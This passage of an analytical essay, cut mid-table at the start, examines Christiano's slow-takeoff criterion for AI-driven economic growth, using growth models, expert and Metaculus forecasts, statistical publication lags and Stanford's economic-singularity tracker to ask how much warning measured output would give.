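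| Every ratio below 4 | Yes | A 24-year doubling ends | First counted doubling of a year or less begins | 7.5 years, including at least 2.7 of abnormal growth if growth never slows | No |
| 5% to 20% growth | No | Growth reaches 5% | Growth reaches 20% | None | They can see the start but must forecast the end |
| Growth above 30%, or output 25% above every earlier year | No | Nothing specified | The first such year | None | No |
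| Transformative AI (tenfold acceleration if widely used) | No | Nothing specified | A capable enough system exists | None | Only by estimating what AI could do |
| AI adds $5 trillion a year | No | AI's contribution reaches $5 trillion | Nothing specified | None | They can estimate the start but must forecast what follows |

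## What growth models and forecasts imply about the length of the warning

The strict four-year criterion guarantees only about ten months of abnormal growth, but the warning is that short only if growth jumps from 3% to 99% almost instantly. In most models of AI-driven growth, output speeds up over years instead, though the number of years varies widely between models. In the two simplest models, the time between growth reaching 5% a year and the start of the first one-year doubling ranges from about one year to nearly forty, depending on the inputs.

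### Growth that feeds on itself

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as output rises. The usual equation is

dY/dt = aY^(1+e)

where Y is world output, a sets the overall pace and e sets how strongly growth accelerates. The growth rate is aY^e. If e is 0, growth is constant. If e is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. For any e above 0, output would reach infinity on a definite date, which no real economy can do, so the equation can only describe the run-up.

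Each doubling is shorter than the last by a factor of r = 2^e, so a four-year doubling is followed by one of 4/r years. The strict criterion is met if that next doubling takes at least a year, which requires r to be at most 4 and e at most 2.

The equation also gives the gap between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling. A doubling that takes D years begins Dr/(r − 1) years before output would become infinite. The four-year doubling therefore ends 4/(r − 1) years before that date, and the one-year doubling begins r/(r − 1) years before it. The difference is (4 − r)/(r − 1) years.

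| e | Each doubling is shorter by a factor of | Gap between the two doublings | Time from 5% growth to the start of the one-year doubling | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 6.2 years | 38 years | Slow |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 18 years | Slow |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 8 months | 12 years | Slow |
| 2 | 4 | None | 9 years | On the boundary |
| 3 | 8 | The doublings overlap | 6 years | Fast |

The gap understates the warning, because growth is already extraordinary during the four-year doubling. With e at 1, the growth rate rises from 13% a year at the start of that doubling to 28% at the end. The fourth column is a better guide to how long people would have. Even with e at 3, which counts as a fast takeoff, they would have about six years, far more than the definition guarantees for a slow one.

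These long warnings depend on growth following one smooth curve from today's rate. If AI moved the economy onto a steeper curve partway through, the warning would lose its early years and be shorter.

### What past growth suggests

Past doublings of world output give a rough idea of e. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists them back to about 3000 BC, using data compiled by the researcher David Roodman. These are the entries since 1100, with the value of e that each ratio implies (negative where growth slowed):

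| Year | Doubling time (years) | Previous doubling time divided by this one | Implied e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1,055 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 1500 | 539 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1820 | 223 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 1870 | 83 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 1913 | 33 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1940 | 31 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1962 | 26 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 1977 | 15 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 2000 | 23 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| 2019 | 19 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

No ratio in the full list reaches 4. The average ratio from the earliest doubling time, 1,293 years, to the latest is about 1.35, which corresponds to an exponent e of about 0.43. On a smooth curve with that exponent, the gap between the four-year and one-year doublings would be about seven and a half years. The sharpest acceleration in the list, a ratio of 2.7 for 1870, would shorten the gap to about nine months.

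The list begins too late to cover most of the period around the start of agriculture in which AI Impacts found their two exceptions. The evidence for the older exception is indirect. Towards the end of the preceding era, output took some 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion. Doubling would have required growth of $1.8 billion, which at that pace would have taken about 45,000 years, well over the test's limit of 24,000. AI Impacts also considered the three centuries after 1300, when output doubled although it had not done so in the previous 1,200 years. They didn't count this case because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then fallen.

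Christiano chose the factor of four because he thought it exceeded any historical precedent. He later accepted that he was wrong, though he suspects that better data would make the exceptions less extreme. If they are real, even a few matter, because agriculture was a new way of producing things, and a curve that fits growth within one system of production may be little help in predicting the arrival of the next.

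Smooth curves have also failed to match recent growth. Roodman's growth model, fitted to the long-run record, gives a 50% chance that annual growth will reach 30% by 2043, according to *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*. But growth has not accelerated steadily over the past century, as the last five rows of the table show. One explanation from growth theory is that for most of history, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke when higher incomes stopped leading people to have more children.

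AI could restore the loop, because people can invest output in building more AI systems. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) show in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that standard models of research-driven growth then become hyperbolic. These models have to allow for ideas becoming harder to find, and the paper uses an estimate for the US economy in which a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%. If doubling all the machines and AI workers also doubles output at a given level of technology, the exponent e is roughly 0.3. The acceleration would then be very drawn out, with about eleven years between the four-year and one-year doublings. But the eleven-year estimate assumes that AI can already substitute for people, and much of the warning depends on how quickly the economy reaches that point.

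### AI as a substitute for human workers

Christiano's reply to *a slow takeoff might still look fast* models that transition by assuming that AI output triples every year and simply adds to human output. If we simplify by holding human output constant, and AI output starts the year at A times human output, total output grows by 2A/(1 + A) over the year.

| AI output at the start of the year (human output = 1) | Growth in total output that year |
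|---|---|
| 1/81 | 2.4% |
| 1/27 | 7% |
| 1/9 | 20% |
| 1/3 | 50% |
| 1 | 100% |

In the four years before the one-year doubling, total output rises by 97.6%, from 1.012 to 2, so the takeoff just misses the criterion. Human output would probably keep growing too. If it grows at 3% a year, total output rises by about 119% over the same four years and the takeoff counts as slow, although the four-year doubling finishes only about ten weeks before the one-year doubling begins.

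With human output growing at 3% a year, the takeoff becomes fast once AI output multiplies by more than about 3.2 annually, so tripling is very close to the boundary.

| Yearly growth of AI output | Gap between the four-year and one-year doublings | Time from 5% growth to the start of the one-year doubling | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1 year | 5.0 years | Slow |
| 3 times | 10 weeks | 3.7 years | Slow |
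| 4 times | The doublings overlap | 2.6 years | Fast |
| 10 times | The doublings overlap | 1.2 years | Fast |

Even the slow takeoffs in this table give less warning than the fast hyperbolic takeoff with e = 3, because their acceleration starts in one small sector, whereas in the hyperbolic model the whole economy speeds up together.

Christiano thought AI output was growing more than threefold a year when he wrote his reply, which on its own would point to a fast takeoff. He still expected a significantly slower takeoff than the simple sum implies, mainly because people and AI can produce more together than they would separately. For example, a system that writes good code but can't manage a long project adds more value with a human manager than alone.

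In a modified version of the model that illustrates the effect, total output is (√H + √A)² instead of H + A, where H is what people could produce alone and A is what AI could produce alone. Together they produce more than the sum of the two, especially when both are large. With A still tripling each year and H constant, growth in the five years before the one-year doubling would be 12%, 19%, 32%, 49% and 73%, compared with 0.8%, 2.4%, 7%, 20% and 50% in the simple sum. The four-year doubling now finishes about 1.8 years before the one-year doubling begins. Complementarity raises output earlier, because AI makes people more productive, but it also delays the point when growth reaches 100%, because human work still limits production.

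Christiano gave perhaps a 30% chance that one source of complementarity, the gap between AI's ability to do short tasks and its ability to do long ones, would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow. He expected other things to slow growth too. AI research needs computers and large experiments as well as researchers, and doubling the number of researchers does not double progress. Investment also becomes harder to multiply once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

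Some of his considerations suggest a shorter warning. AI companies might use most of their AI systems to improve AI, while few people elsewhere use them. Progress could then speed up when AI is doing the work of millions of people, long before it matches the billions in the world economy. The value of each additional system could also rise sharply as systems improve. One participant in the discussion thought complementarity was so low that it could be ignored in practice, in which case the simple sum would apply again and the warning would be short.

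### What partial automation does to growth

Economists study the same question by dividing production into tasks and asking what happens when machines take over some of them. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the tasks that machines have not taken over limit total output even if output from the automated ones is unlimited.

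Some models produce very fast growth despite bottlenecks. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, links investment in AI to automation and growth, with σ at about 0.6 by default. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, and 30% a year at 50–70%. They then also assumed that developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors are unsure how far automation can go, and that workers can't move to other tasks. With all three assumptions, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it passed 30% around full automation.

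These results favour a slow takeoff. In the default version, output is growing fast enough to double in four years while people still do most tasks, so the criterion is met unless AI takes over those tasks within a few years. When the slowing factors are included, more of the acceleration comes late.

The model's dates are much less credible than this general pattern. By default it predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion Stargate project. It leaves out the time technologies take to spread and the robots physical work would need, but it also leaves out general productivity improvements, which would make growth faster.

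Erdil and Besiroglu describe two other routes to fast growth, one of which needs no technological progress. If an AI system that replaces a worker costs about $15,000 to build, and the economy invests at least 20% of its output, the stock of AI workers grows fast enough to sustain economic growth of more than 30% a year. They get this cost by assuming that matching a human brain takes 10^15 computing operations a second. If it takes ten times as many, growth that fast looks unlikely at the hardware prices they used, though prices are falling.

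The other route is a one-off jump in output. With σ at 0.5, making 90% of tasks almost free to perform would raise output 100-fold. Annual growth would then depend on the length of the rollout, at about 58% if it took ten years and 26% if it took twenty. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the calculation assumes unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, whereas the world's computers at the time could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

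Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume much tighter bottlenecks. They set σ at 0.3 and call the remaining tasks "weak links". Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, and in their model unlimited free software would raise output by less than 2%. Unlimited free cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth, but if σ were 0.75, output would more than triple.

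The two papers also make different assumptions about the workers and equipment that automation frees. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, the rest of the economy produces as much as before. In Erdil and Besiroglu's, all the freed workers and equipment move to the tasks that AI can't do, which raises the output of those bottleneck tasks. If σ is 0.3 and AI automates 90% of tasks, output rises about 2.7-fold if nothing moves and about 27-fold if everything does. Real workers would move, but slowly, because retraining an accountant as an electrician takes more than a month. This delay would spread out the boom and lengthen the warning.

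Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, letting labour and capital move and automation speed up research. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, US income per person grows at only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 6.1% by 2030 and 9.6% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. This extreme case starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual trend.

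Their simplified equation for the extreme case is hyperbolic, with e at about 1.06. The gap between the four-year and one-year doublings would be about 1.8 years, so the takeoff would count as slow. More than 17 years would pass between 5% growth and the start of the one-year doubling. The equation is only a rough guide, since it reaches infinity in 23 years, while the full simulation takes about 40.

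Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come late. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) interprets this to mean that the changes will take a few decades. Others accept much of the framework but expect automation sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has 13% growth by 2040, but itself predicts at least 30% by then.

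Bottlenecks delay the acceleration, but they do not always make it gradual. If AI takes over the last essential tasks one at a time over decades, growth rises slowly and people have a long warning. If a single generation of AI can do all of them, growth could stay close to normal until that generation arrives and then jump. The second case resembles the threshold Yudkowsky describes, and a low σ makes it more worrying because the tasks automated earlier would have raised output so little.

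Newer models add feedback loops that could shorten the acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors, each of which makes research in the others more productive. Growth explodes if these links and the extra research funded by higher output outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. If output followed a single hyperbolic curve from 3% growth to infinity in six years, e would be about 5.6. The takeoff would be fast, with about two and a half years between 5% growth and the start of the one-year doubling.

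*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes another feedback loop, in which companies collect data as they produce things and use the data to automate more tasks. In the model, accumulating either data or capital alone gives finite growth, but accumulating both can produce runaway growth.

Growth in economic models can also level off at a fast rate. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares 14 forecasts, which range from 0.07 to 30 extra percentage points of growth a year. In one, by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, growth reaches about 18% a year if full automation takes twenty years. If it takes five, output doubles every four years. An economy that settled at that pace would complete the four-year doubling in Christiano's criterion but never the one-year doubling.

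### How likely people think a slow takeoff is

Christiano gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance when he proposed the criterion in 2018, and raised this to 40–50% in his later reply to *a slow takeoff might still look fast*. He put almost all of that probability on worlds close to the boundary, and gave a sudden leap of the kind Yudkowsky describes less than a 10% chance. His higher estimate doesn't imply much less warning, because in the substitution model, worlds just on the fast side of the boundary still have around three years between 5% growth and the one-year doubling.

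He also thought the same events could count as a fast or a slow takeoff, depending on how statisticians value AI research compared with other mental work when they measure output.

Kokotajlo expects a fast takeoff by this definition. Around the end of 2024, he argued that recent progress made this look more likely because superintelligence seemed only a few years away. Companies would have little time to spread less powerful systems through the economy and double its output first, and once superintelligence arrived, output would double in a year or less. By his reasoning, whether a four-year doubling comes first depends on when superintelligence arrives, since the same rate of deployment would produce one if superintelligence is fifteen years away but not if it is three.

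Yudkowsky has endorsed a summary of his position that puts the chance of meeting the criterion far below 30%. On this view, too many things have to go right: researchers must find AI that is powerful enough to transform the economy but not powerful enough to lead quickly to superintelligence, companies must use it widely, and regulators must let them. Davidson's guess is in between. He expects a couple of doublings to each be three or four times shorter than the one before, followed by smaller reductions, but he gives more than a 20% chance that at least one doubling will be more than eight times shorter than the one before.

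In April 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave the criterion a 57% chance of being met. That figure and the 61% on Metaculus for the eight-year version are both hard to reconcile with the 43% that forecasters gave a simpler question there, WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020), which asks whether output will double in any four-year interval before 2050.

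The question on the criterion is also due to resolve in 2050. It can resolve yes by then only if a four-year doubling has happened, so its probability should be at most 43%. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Forecasters may also have treated the 57% as the chance of a slow takeoff if a takeoff happens. In that case, they gave a fast takeoff a 43% chance, which is within Christiano's revised range.

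Other Metaculus forecasts from 2025 suggest that many people doubt a takeoff will happen soon. Forecasters gave a 58% chance of at least one year of 30% growth in the 15 years after human-level AI. Their median date for the first year in which output is 30% above any earlier year was 2055.

A low probability for the criterion can therefore mean several different things:

| What happens to world output | Four-year doubling | One-year doubling | Is the criterion met? |
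|---|---|---|---|
| Growth accelerates smoothly, with e at 1 | Yes | Yes, two years later | Yes |
| AI output grows tenfold a year from a small base | Not in time | Yes | No |
| Growth settles at 19% | Yes | Never | Unclear |
| Growth never exceeds 5% | Never | Never | No |
| Growth stays at 5% until AI kills everyone | Never | Never | No |

The criterion fails in the last three "no" rows for different reasons. Only the economy with tenfold growth in AI output has a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense. The growth scenarios in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) include Yudkowsky's prediction of 5% growth before extinction and one in which growth reaches 30% a year by the end of the decade. Judged by output alone, Yudkowsky's scenario would look like a mild boom until extinction.

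Most economists expect no takeoff. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists' median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. In that scenario, their median forecast was 3.5% growth by 2050, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. The May 2026 working paper of the same title puts experts' forecast for this scenario at around 4%.

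Even at 7% a year, the top of the economists' range, output would take about ten years to double, which would satisfy only the sixteen-year clause of the chained criterion. The forecasts are for the United States, but the whole world would have to grow far faster than 7% a year to meet the four-year test. The economists cited slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country.

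According to the working paper, experts disagree mostly because they expect highly capable AI to have different effects on the economy, and much less because they expect it to arrive at different times. More evidence of rapid AI progress may therefore not change their minds.

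## How soon economic statistics would show the acceleration

In the substitution models, the first one-year doubling of world output starts one to five years after growth reaches 5% a year. People would recognize the acceleration only after a delay, because statistical agencies have to collect data, publish a first estimate and correct it, and economists then have to decide whether a high figure means anything. A delay of several months hardly matters in ordinary economic policy, but it could use up much of the warning before a takeoff.

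### From activity to a published figure

The United States has some of the fastest official statistics among large economies. Its Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes an advance estimate of gross domestic product (GDP), the national counterpart of world output, about 30 days after each quarter ends. It publishes a second estimate at about 60 days and a third at about 90, then revises the figures again every year. According to BEA (2026), comprehensive sources such as tax records can take months or years to arrive, and if it waited for the full economic census, it could publish GDP only every five years.

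The early figures are therefore provisional. In BEA (2023), the average revision to annualized quarterly growth from the first estimate is 0.5 percentage points by the second estimate, 0.6 points by the third and 1.2 points by the latest available. BEA (2021) calculates that about nine in ten revisions from the first estimate to the second should fall between −0.94 and +1.14 points.

The figures for 2026 have moved by about this much. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised annualized third-quarter growth to 4.3%, from the 3.4% estimated four weeks earlier, mainly because of new data on investment and consumer spending. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) left second-quarter growth at 1.5%, but BEA has since raised it to 2.2%. Errors of this size matter at the start of an acceleration, when AI might be adding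 only a point or two to growth, though they would hardly matter if the economy were growing at 30%.

Publication can also be delayed. Because of a government shutdown, the first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 came out twelve weeks after the quarter ended, in BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025). Even when a figure is published on time, people may not believe it. EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026) reports that after the upward revision of November 2026, which was less than one percentage point, President Trump alleged that the change was deliberate and called for an investigation.

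World figures take longer. IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) is the autumn edition of a survey published each April and October, with shorter updates in January and July. The World Bank publishes its outlook in January and June, and the June edition, World Bank (2026), used data up to 2 June. So a figure for world growth in a given year exists within a few months of the year's end, but IMF staff have to estimate the part for which they lack national data. When the IMF compiled its tables in April 2026, it had actual annual output figures for 2025 from China, France and Brazil. The latest figures from Belgium, Algeria and Angola were for 2024, and those from the Central African Republic were for 2019, according to the country notes in IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

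Most revisions to the world total are small. IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025), published in October, put world growth at 3.5% for 2023 and 3.3% for 2024. By the following April, those estimates had changed to 3.3% and 3.4%. Estimates for individual countries can change much more. Nigeria recently raised its estimate of 2019 output by 40.8%, after its statisticians started counting activities they had previously missed, including parts of the digital economy. Statisticians are likely to miss a new, fast-growing sector at first.

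Six to twelve months is therefore a fair allowance for the publication lag of a reasonably reliable annual world figure.

None of the totals available in early December 2026 looks abnormal. In January, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) forecast world growth of 3.3% for 2026. By April the IMF had lowered its forecast to 3.1%, where it remains. In October it found that 32 countries accounted for 95% of the growth, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). US growth was fast in the third quarter, at 4.3%, but Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026) reports a nowcast of 2.9% for the fourth. Nowcasts are estimates that economists make from monthly data before the quarter is over. They shorten the lag but have more error.

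### Why one high figure is ambiguous

World output grew 6.7% in 2021, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). That is well above Davidson's 5% threshold, which growth had last passed in 2006, by his figures. But the world was recovering from the pandemic. Output had fallen 2.7% in 2020, so growth averaged only 1.9% a year over the two years.

Waiting for a second year of data would not have prevented the false alarm. Growth was 3.8% in 2022 and averaged about 5.2% over 2021 and 2022, which would have triggered a rule requiring a two-year average above 5%. Comparing output with its earlier path works better. If output had grown 3% a year from 2019, it would have been 6.1% higher by 2021, but it was only 3.8% higher. World output was still about 2% below its old path, which shows that the growth in 2021 was a rebound.

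This comparison removes recoveries but leaves ordinary booms and noise. Quarterly figures are especially erratic. US growth rose from an annual rate of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4% in the second, but had fallen to 0.2% by the fourth, according to the revised series in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). Extrapolating from the second quarter would have produced a forecast that was wrong within months.

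Economists who study growth usually deal with the problem by requiring an acceleration to last. In *Growth Accelerations* (2005), Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik looked for countries where output per person grew by an average of at least 3.5% a year over eight years, at least two percentage points faster than before, and ended above its previous peak. The test suits their purpose of finding past accelerations and asking what set them off.

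A test that needs eight years of data would be far too slow as an alarm. On the path where AI output triples every year, world growth first exceeds 5% over a full year in the year that ends three years before the one-year doubling begins. Eight years of data from the start of that year would not be complete until three years after the doubling had ended. A shorter test would detect an acceleration sooner but produce more false alarms like the one in 2022. Anyone who has to act during a takeoff faces this trade-off, because it would take several more years of growth to confirm that the acceleration was real.

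### How a world total dilutes a local boom

The four-year criterion applies to world output, but an AI boom would probably start in a few economies. Its effect on measured world output would depend on how large those economies are and how statisticians convert their output into a common currency.

There are two usual methods. Converting at market exchange rates gives the United States 26.1% of world output in 2025, a figure that Statistics Times (2025) calculates from IMF data. Converting at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower prices in poorer countries, gives it only 14.6%. The IMF uses purchasing power parity for its headline world growth rate. If growth in the rest of the world stays at 3%, an American boom would affect the total as follows:

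| US growth in the year | World growth, purchasing power parity | World growth, market exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| 19% | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 9.9% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 17.2% | 28.3% |

If the United States doubled its output in a year, the IMF's headline figure for world growth would still be below the 19% a year needed for a steady four-year doubling. If US output grew by 10%, a rate no large rich country has sustained in modern times, the world figure would be 4.0%, which people could easily mistake for a good year.

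If US output then went on doubling every year, the world would complete its four-year doubling 2.1 years after the boom began at market exchange rates, or 2.8 years after it began at purchasing power parity. By that time the US economy would be at least four times its original size. (The calculation keeps the 2025 prices and exchange rates, which would certainly change in such a boom.)

Fast growth in a small economy barely affects the world total. Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, grew 8.7% in 2025 and 12.4% in the year to its fourth quarter, while the world grew 3.4%. Guyana's output more than quintupled between 2019 and 2024 because the country began pumping offshore oil, so very fast growth in a small economy need not have anything to do with AI.

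Watching large countries separately therefore gives an earlier signal than watching the world as a whole, and if the boom starts in the United States, the figures also come out sooner. The disadvantage is that there are many countries to watch, and in most years at least one of them has unusual economic figures.

### A worked example

The table shows the substitution model year by year, with AI output tripling every year and human output growing at 3%. At these rates, the takeoff only just counts as slow. The table assumes that each annual world output figure appears six to twelve months after the year ends.

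Official annual growth compares average output during one year with average output during the year before. When growth is speeding up, this figure is lower than growth from the start of the year to its end, because the average gives as much weight to January as to December. The third column shows what the IMF would report.

| Year ends | Growth from start to end of year | Growth as officially reported | When the figure appears |
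|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years before the one-year doubling begins | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3 to 3.5 years before |
| 3 years before | 5.6% | 4.6% | 2 to 2.5 years before |
| 2 years before | 10% | 7.7% | 1 to 1.5 years before |
| 1 year before | 23% | 16% | 0 to 6 months before |
| As it begins | 52% | 37% | 6 to 12 months after it begins |
| As it ends | 100% | 77% | 6 to 12 months after it ends |

The first of these figures, 3.6%, would attract no attention. People would argue about 4.6%, but the world economy has grown faster than that in some years without AI. The first figure unlike anything in recent decades would be 7.7%, since it exceeds even the 2021 rebound and doesn't follow a slump. It would appear 12 to 18 months before the one-year doubling began, when more than half of the 3.7 years between 5% growth and that doubling would already have passed.

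Anyone who waited for the four-year doubling to finish would find out even later. It finishes about ten weeks before the one-year doubling begins, so the official figure confirming it would arrive four to ten months after the one-year doubling had started.

Faster statistics would give much more warning. If every country published as quickly as the United States, a quarter in which output grew at an annual rate of 10% would show up in the data about 2.3 years before the one-year doubling began. People would still have to trust a single quarter's figures, but figures for the next two quarters would follow at three-month intervals.

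Annual world figures would help less if AI output grew tenfold each year instead of tripling. The last one published before the one-year doubling began would then show growth of about 3.5%, an ordinary rate. The next would show about 7%, but it would come out after the doubling was under way. The shortest takeoff that the strict four-year criterion counts as slow has ten months of abnormal growth, so quarterly national figures are the only official output data likely to arrive in time.

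### Signals that may move earlier

One earlier signal is the size of the AI sector. In a world economy the size of 2025's (about $118 trillion at market exchange rates), AI output on the tripling path is roughly $540 billion a year five years before the one-year doubling begins, and $1.6 trillion four years before. World growth is still between 3% and 4% at both dates. Someone who saw a half-trillion-dollar industry triple two years in a row would have reason for concern long before the acceleration was clear in total world output.

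Large AI companies report or discuss their revenue at least quarterly, so the lag is short. But revenue is only a rough guide to output. If one company sells computing power to another, which sells a chatbot to a third, adding up their revenues counts the same work several times. Users may also get far more value from a system than they pay for it. A more basic problem is that many young industries triple their revenue for a year or two. The forecast depends on the tripling continuing for another four or five years, which past revenue cannot establish.

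Investment in data centres rises even earlier, because companies have to build them before the systems inside can earn anything, and the construction adds to GDP as it happens. In the third quarter of 2026, faster investment was one of the two main reasons US growth accelerated. But imports rose too, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. A country that fills its data centres with foreign chips therefore gets a smaller boost than the spending suggests, and part of an American building boom appears as growth in Taiwan. Investment also depends on what companies hope to earn, and those hopes can be wrong. In January the IMF listed a re-evaluation of expectations about technology among the main risks to the world economy. A building boom that ends in disappointment would look much the same at the start as one that ends in takeoff.

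Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a more direct measure of AI's effect than GDP. If AI lets the same workforce produce more, productivity has to rise, whereas hiring more people can raise GDP without raising productivity. But agencies calculate productivity from the same output data as GDP, so they publish it no sooner and revise it whenever those data are revised.

Capital's share of national income, which goes to the owners of machines, software and buildings rather than to workers, could rise before output does. If companies replaced staff with equally productive AI, they would produce no more than before but pay less of their income in wages. The share also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker competition between companies or a shift towards industries that employ few people.

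Financial market prices have no publication lag. Share prices rise when investors expect higher profits, so if investors were rational and foresaw explosive growth, prices might move years before it began. But share prices are hard to interpret, because competition could pass most of the gains from AI to customers instead of shareholders. Faster expected growth also tends to raise interest rates, which reduces what future profits are worth today.

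Interest rates may be the better market signal. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. Companies that can earn high returns from new machines will also pay more to borrow. Both effects raise the real (after-inflation) interest rate. But heavy government borrowing also raises it, and fear of extinction might too, since people who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save. Rates also reflect only what investors believe, so if most of them agree with the economists who expect growth of 2.5%, rates will stay low even if a takeoff is coming.

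### Stanford's tracker

Each signal has other possible causes, so it makes sense to watch several at once. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows twelve indicators for the United States, which the lab updates monthly. It builds on a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who proposed six tests for whether an economy was approaching a period of rapid growth driven by automation and concluded that such a period was not near. The lab uses three of his tests, leaves out the three that are hard to measure or interpret, and adds other indicators, including interest rates and energy use.

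The method compares each indicator with its own history:

1. The researchers fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measure how far and for how long the indicator tends to stray from it.
2. They simulate many possible paths after 2019 with the same kind of fluctuations, but centre them on the trend's 2010 level instead of letting the trend continue.
3. They compare a one-year average of the real data with the simulated range. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and everything between is neutral.

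The tracker doesn't merge the results into a single score. On 1 July 2026 they stood as follows:

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private non-residential assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing and other information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
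| Neutral | Growth in output; growth in labour productivity; growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain); growth in energy consumption; two measures of how much of the money spent on a product ends up with capital, counting all its suppliers |
| Contradictory | None |

The lab's verdict was that there was "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

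Six of the twelve indicators pointed towards transformation and none against, but some would be expected to point that way by chance. If nothing unusual were happening and the simulations were accurate, each indicator would have a 20% chance of reaching at least the mild category and a 5% chance of reaching the strong one. Twelve indicators would therefore produce two or three false signals on average. If the indicators were independent, the chance of at least one strong reading would be 46%, and the chance of at least two would be 12%.

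On the same assumption, six or more signals would occur at once only about 2% of the time, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the July reading. But the indicators are not independent, since two measure software's place among business assets and two measure energy, so a single development can trigger more than one.

The decision to hold the trend flat after 2010 matters more. If an indicator was already rising steadily before 2019 and kept rising at the same pace, by 2026 it would be sixteen years of growth above the centre of the simulated range. It could then count as strong evidence without any change in its trend. The researchers chose this baseline deliberately, because they regard a persistent trend as evidence in itself. But the lab describes both strong readings as continuing a historical upward trend. Capital's share was rising long before anyone could have attributed the rise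 to modern AI, so its reading is weak evidence about whether an acceleration has begun.

Small movements also change the count. *Tracking the economic singularity*, an earlier edition from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, rated real interest rates as neutral, and by July they had become mild evidence. The earlier edition cautioned that its indicators were consistent with explosive growth but "not necessarily proof" that it was coming.

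Growth in output and productivity would be the most convincing indicators, but they are still neutral and are among the slowest to respond. Averaging over a year reduces noise but delays the signal by about another six months. The lab says it focuses on direct economic effects and leaves out more speculative leading indicators, so the tracker includes neither AI companies' revenue nor share prices. The tracker is therefore better suited to confirming an acceleration than to giving early warning of one.

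## Why large AI progress may not raise measured output

Even if world output were published without any lag, a takeoff might hardly show in it. Output is an average across very different goods, and a good counts for less when people spend less of their money on it.

### How statisticians add up output

Haircuts, steel and software have no common unit. To combine them into one growth rate, statisticians weight the growth in each good's quantity by its share of spending. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes the formula as

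g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ

where gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i and σᵢ is its share of spending. If people spend 20% of their money on a good, producing 1% more of it adds 0.2% to output.

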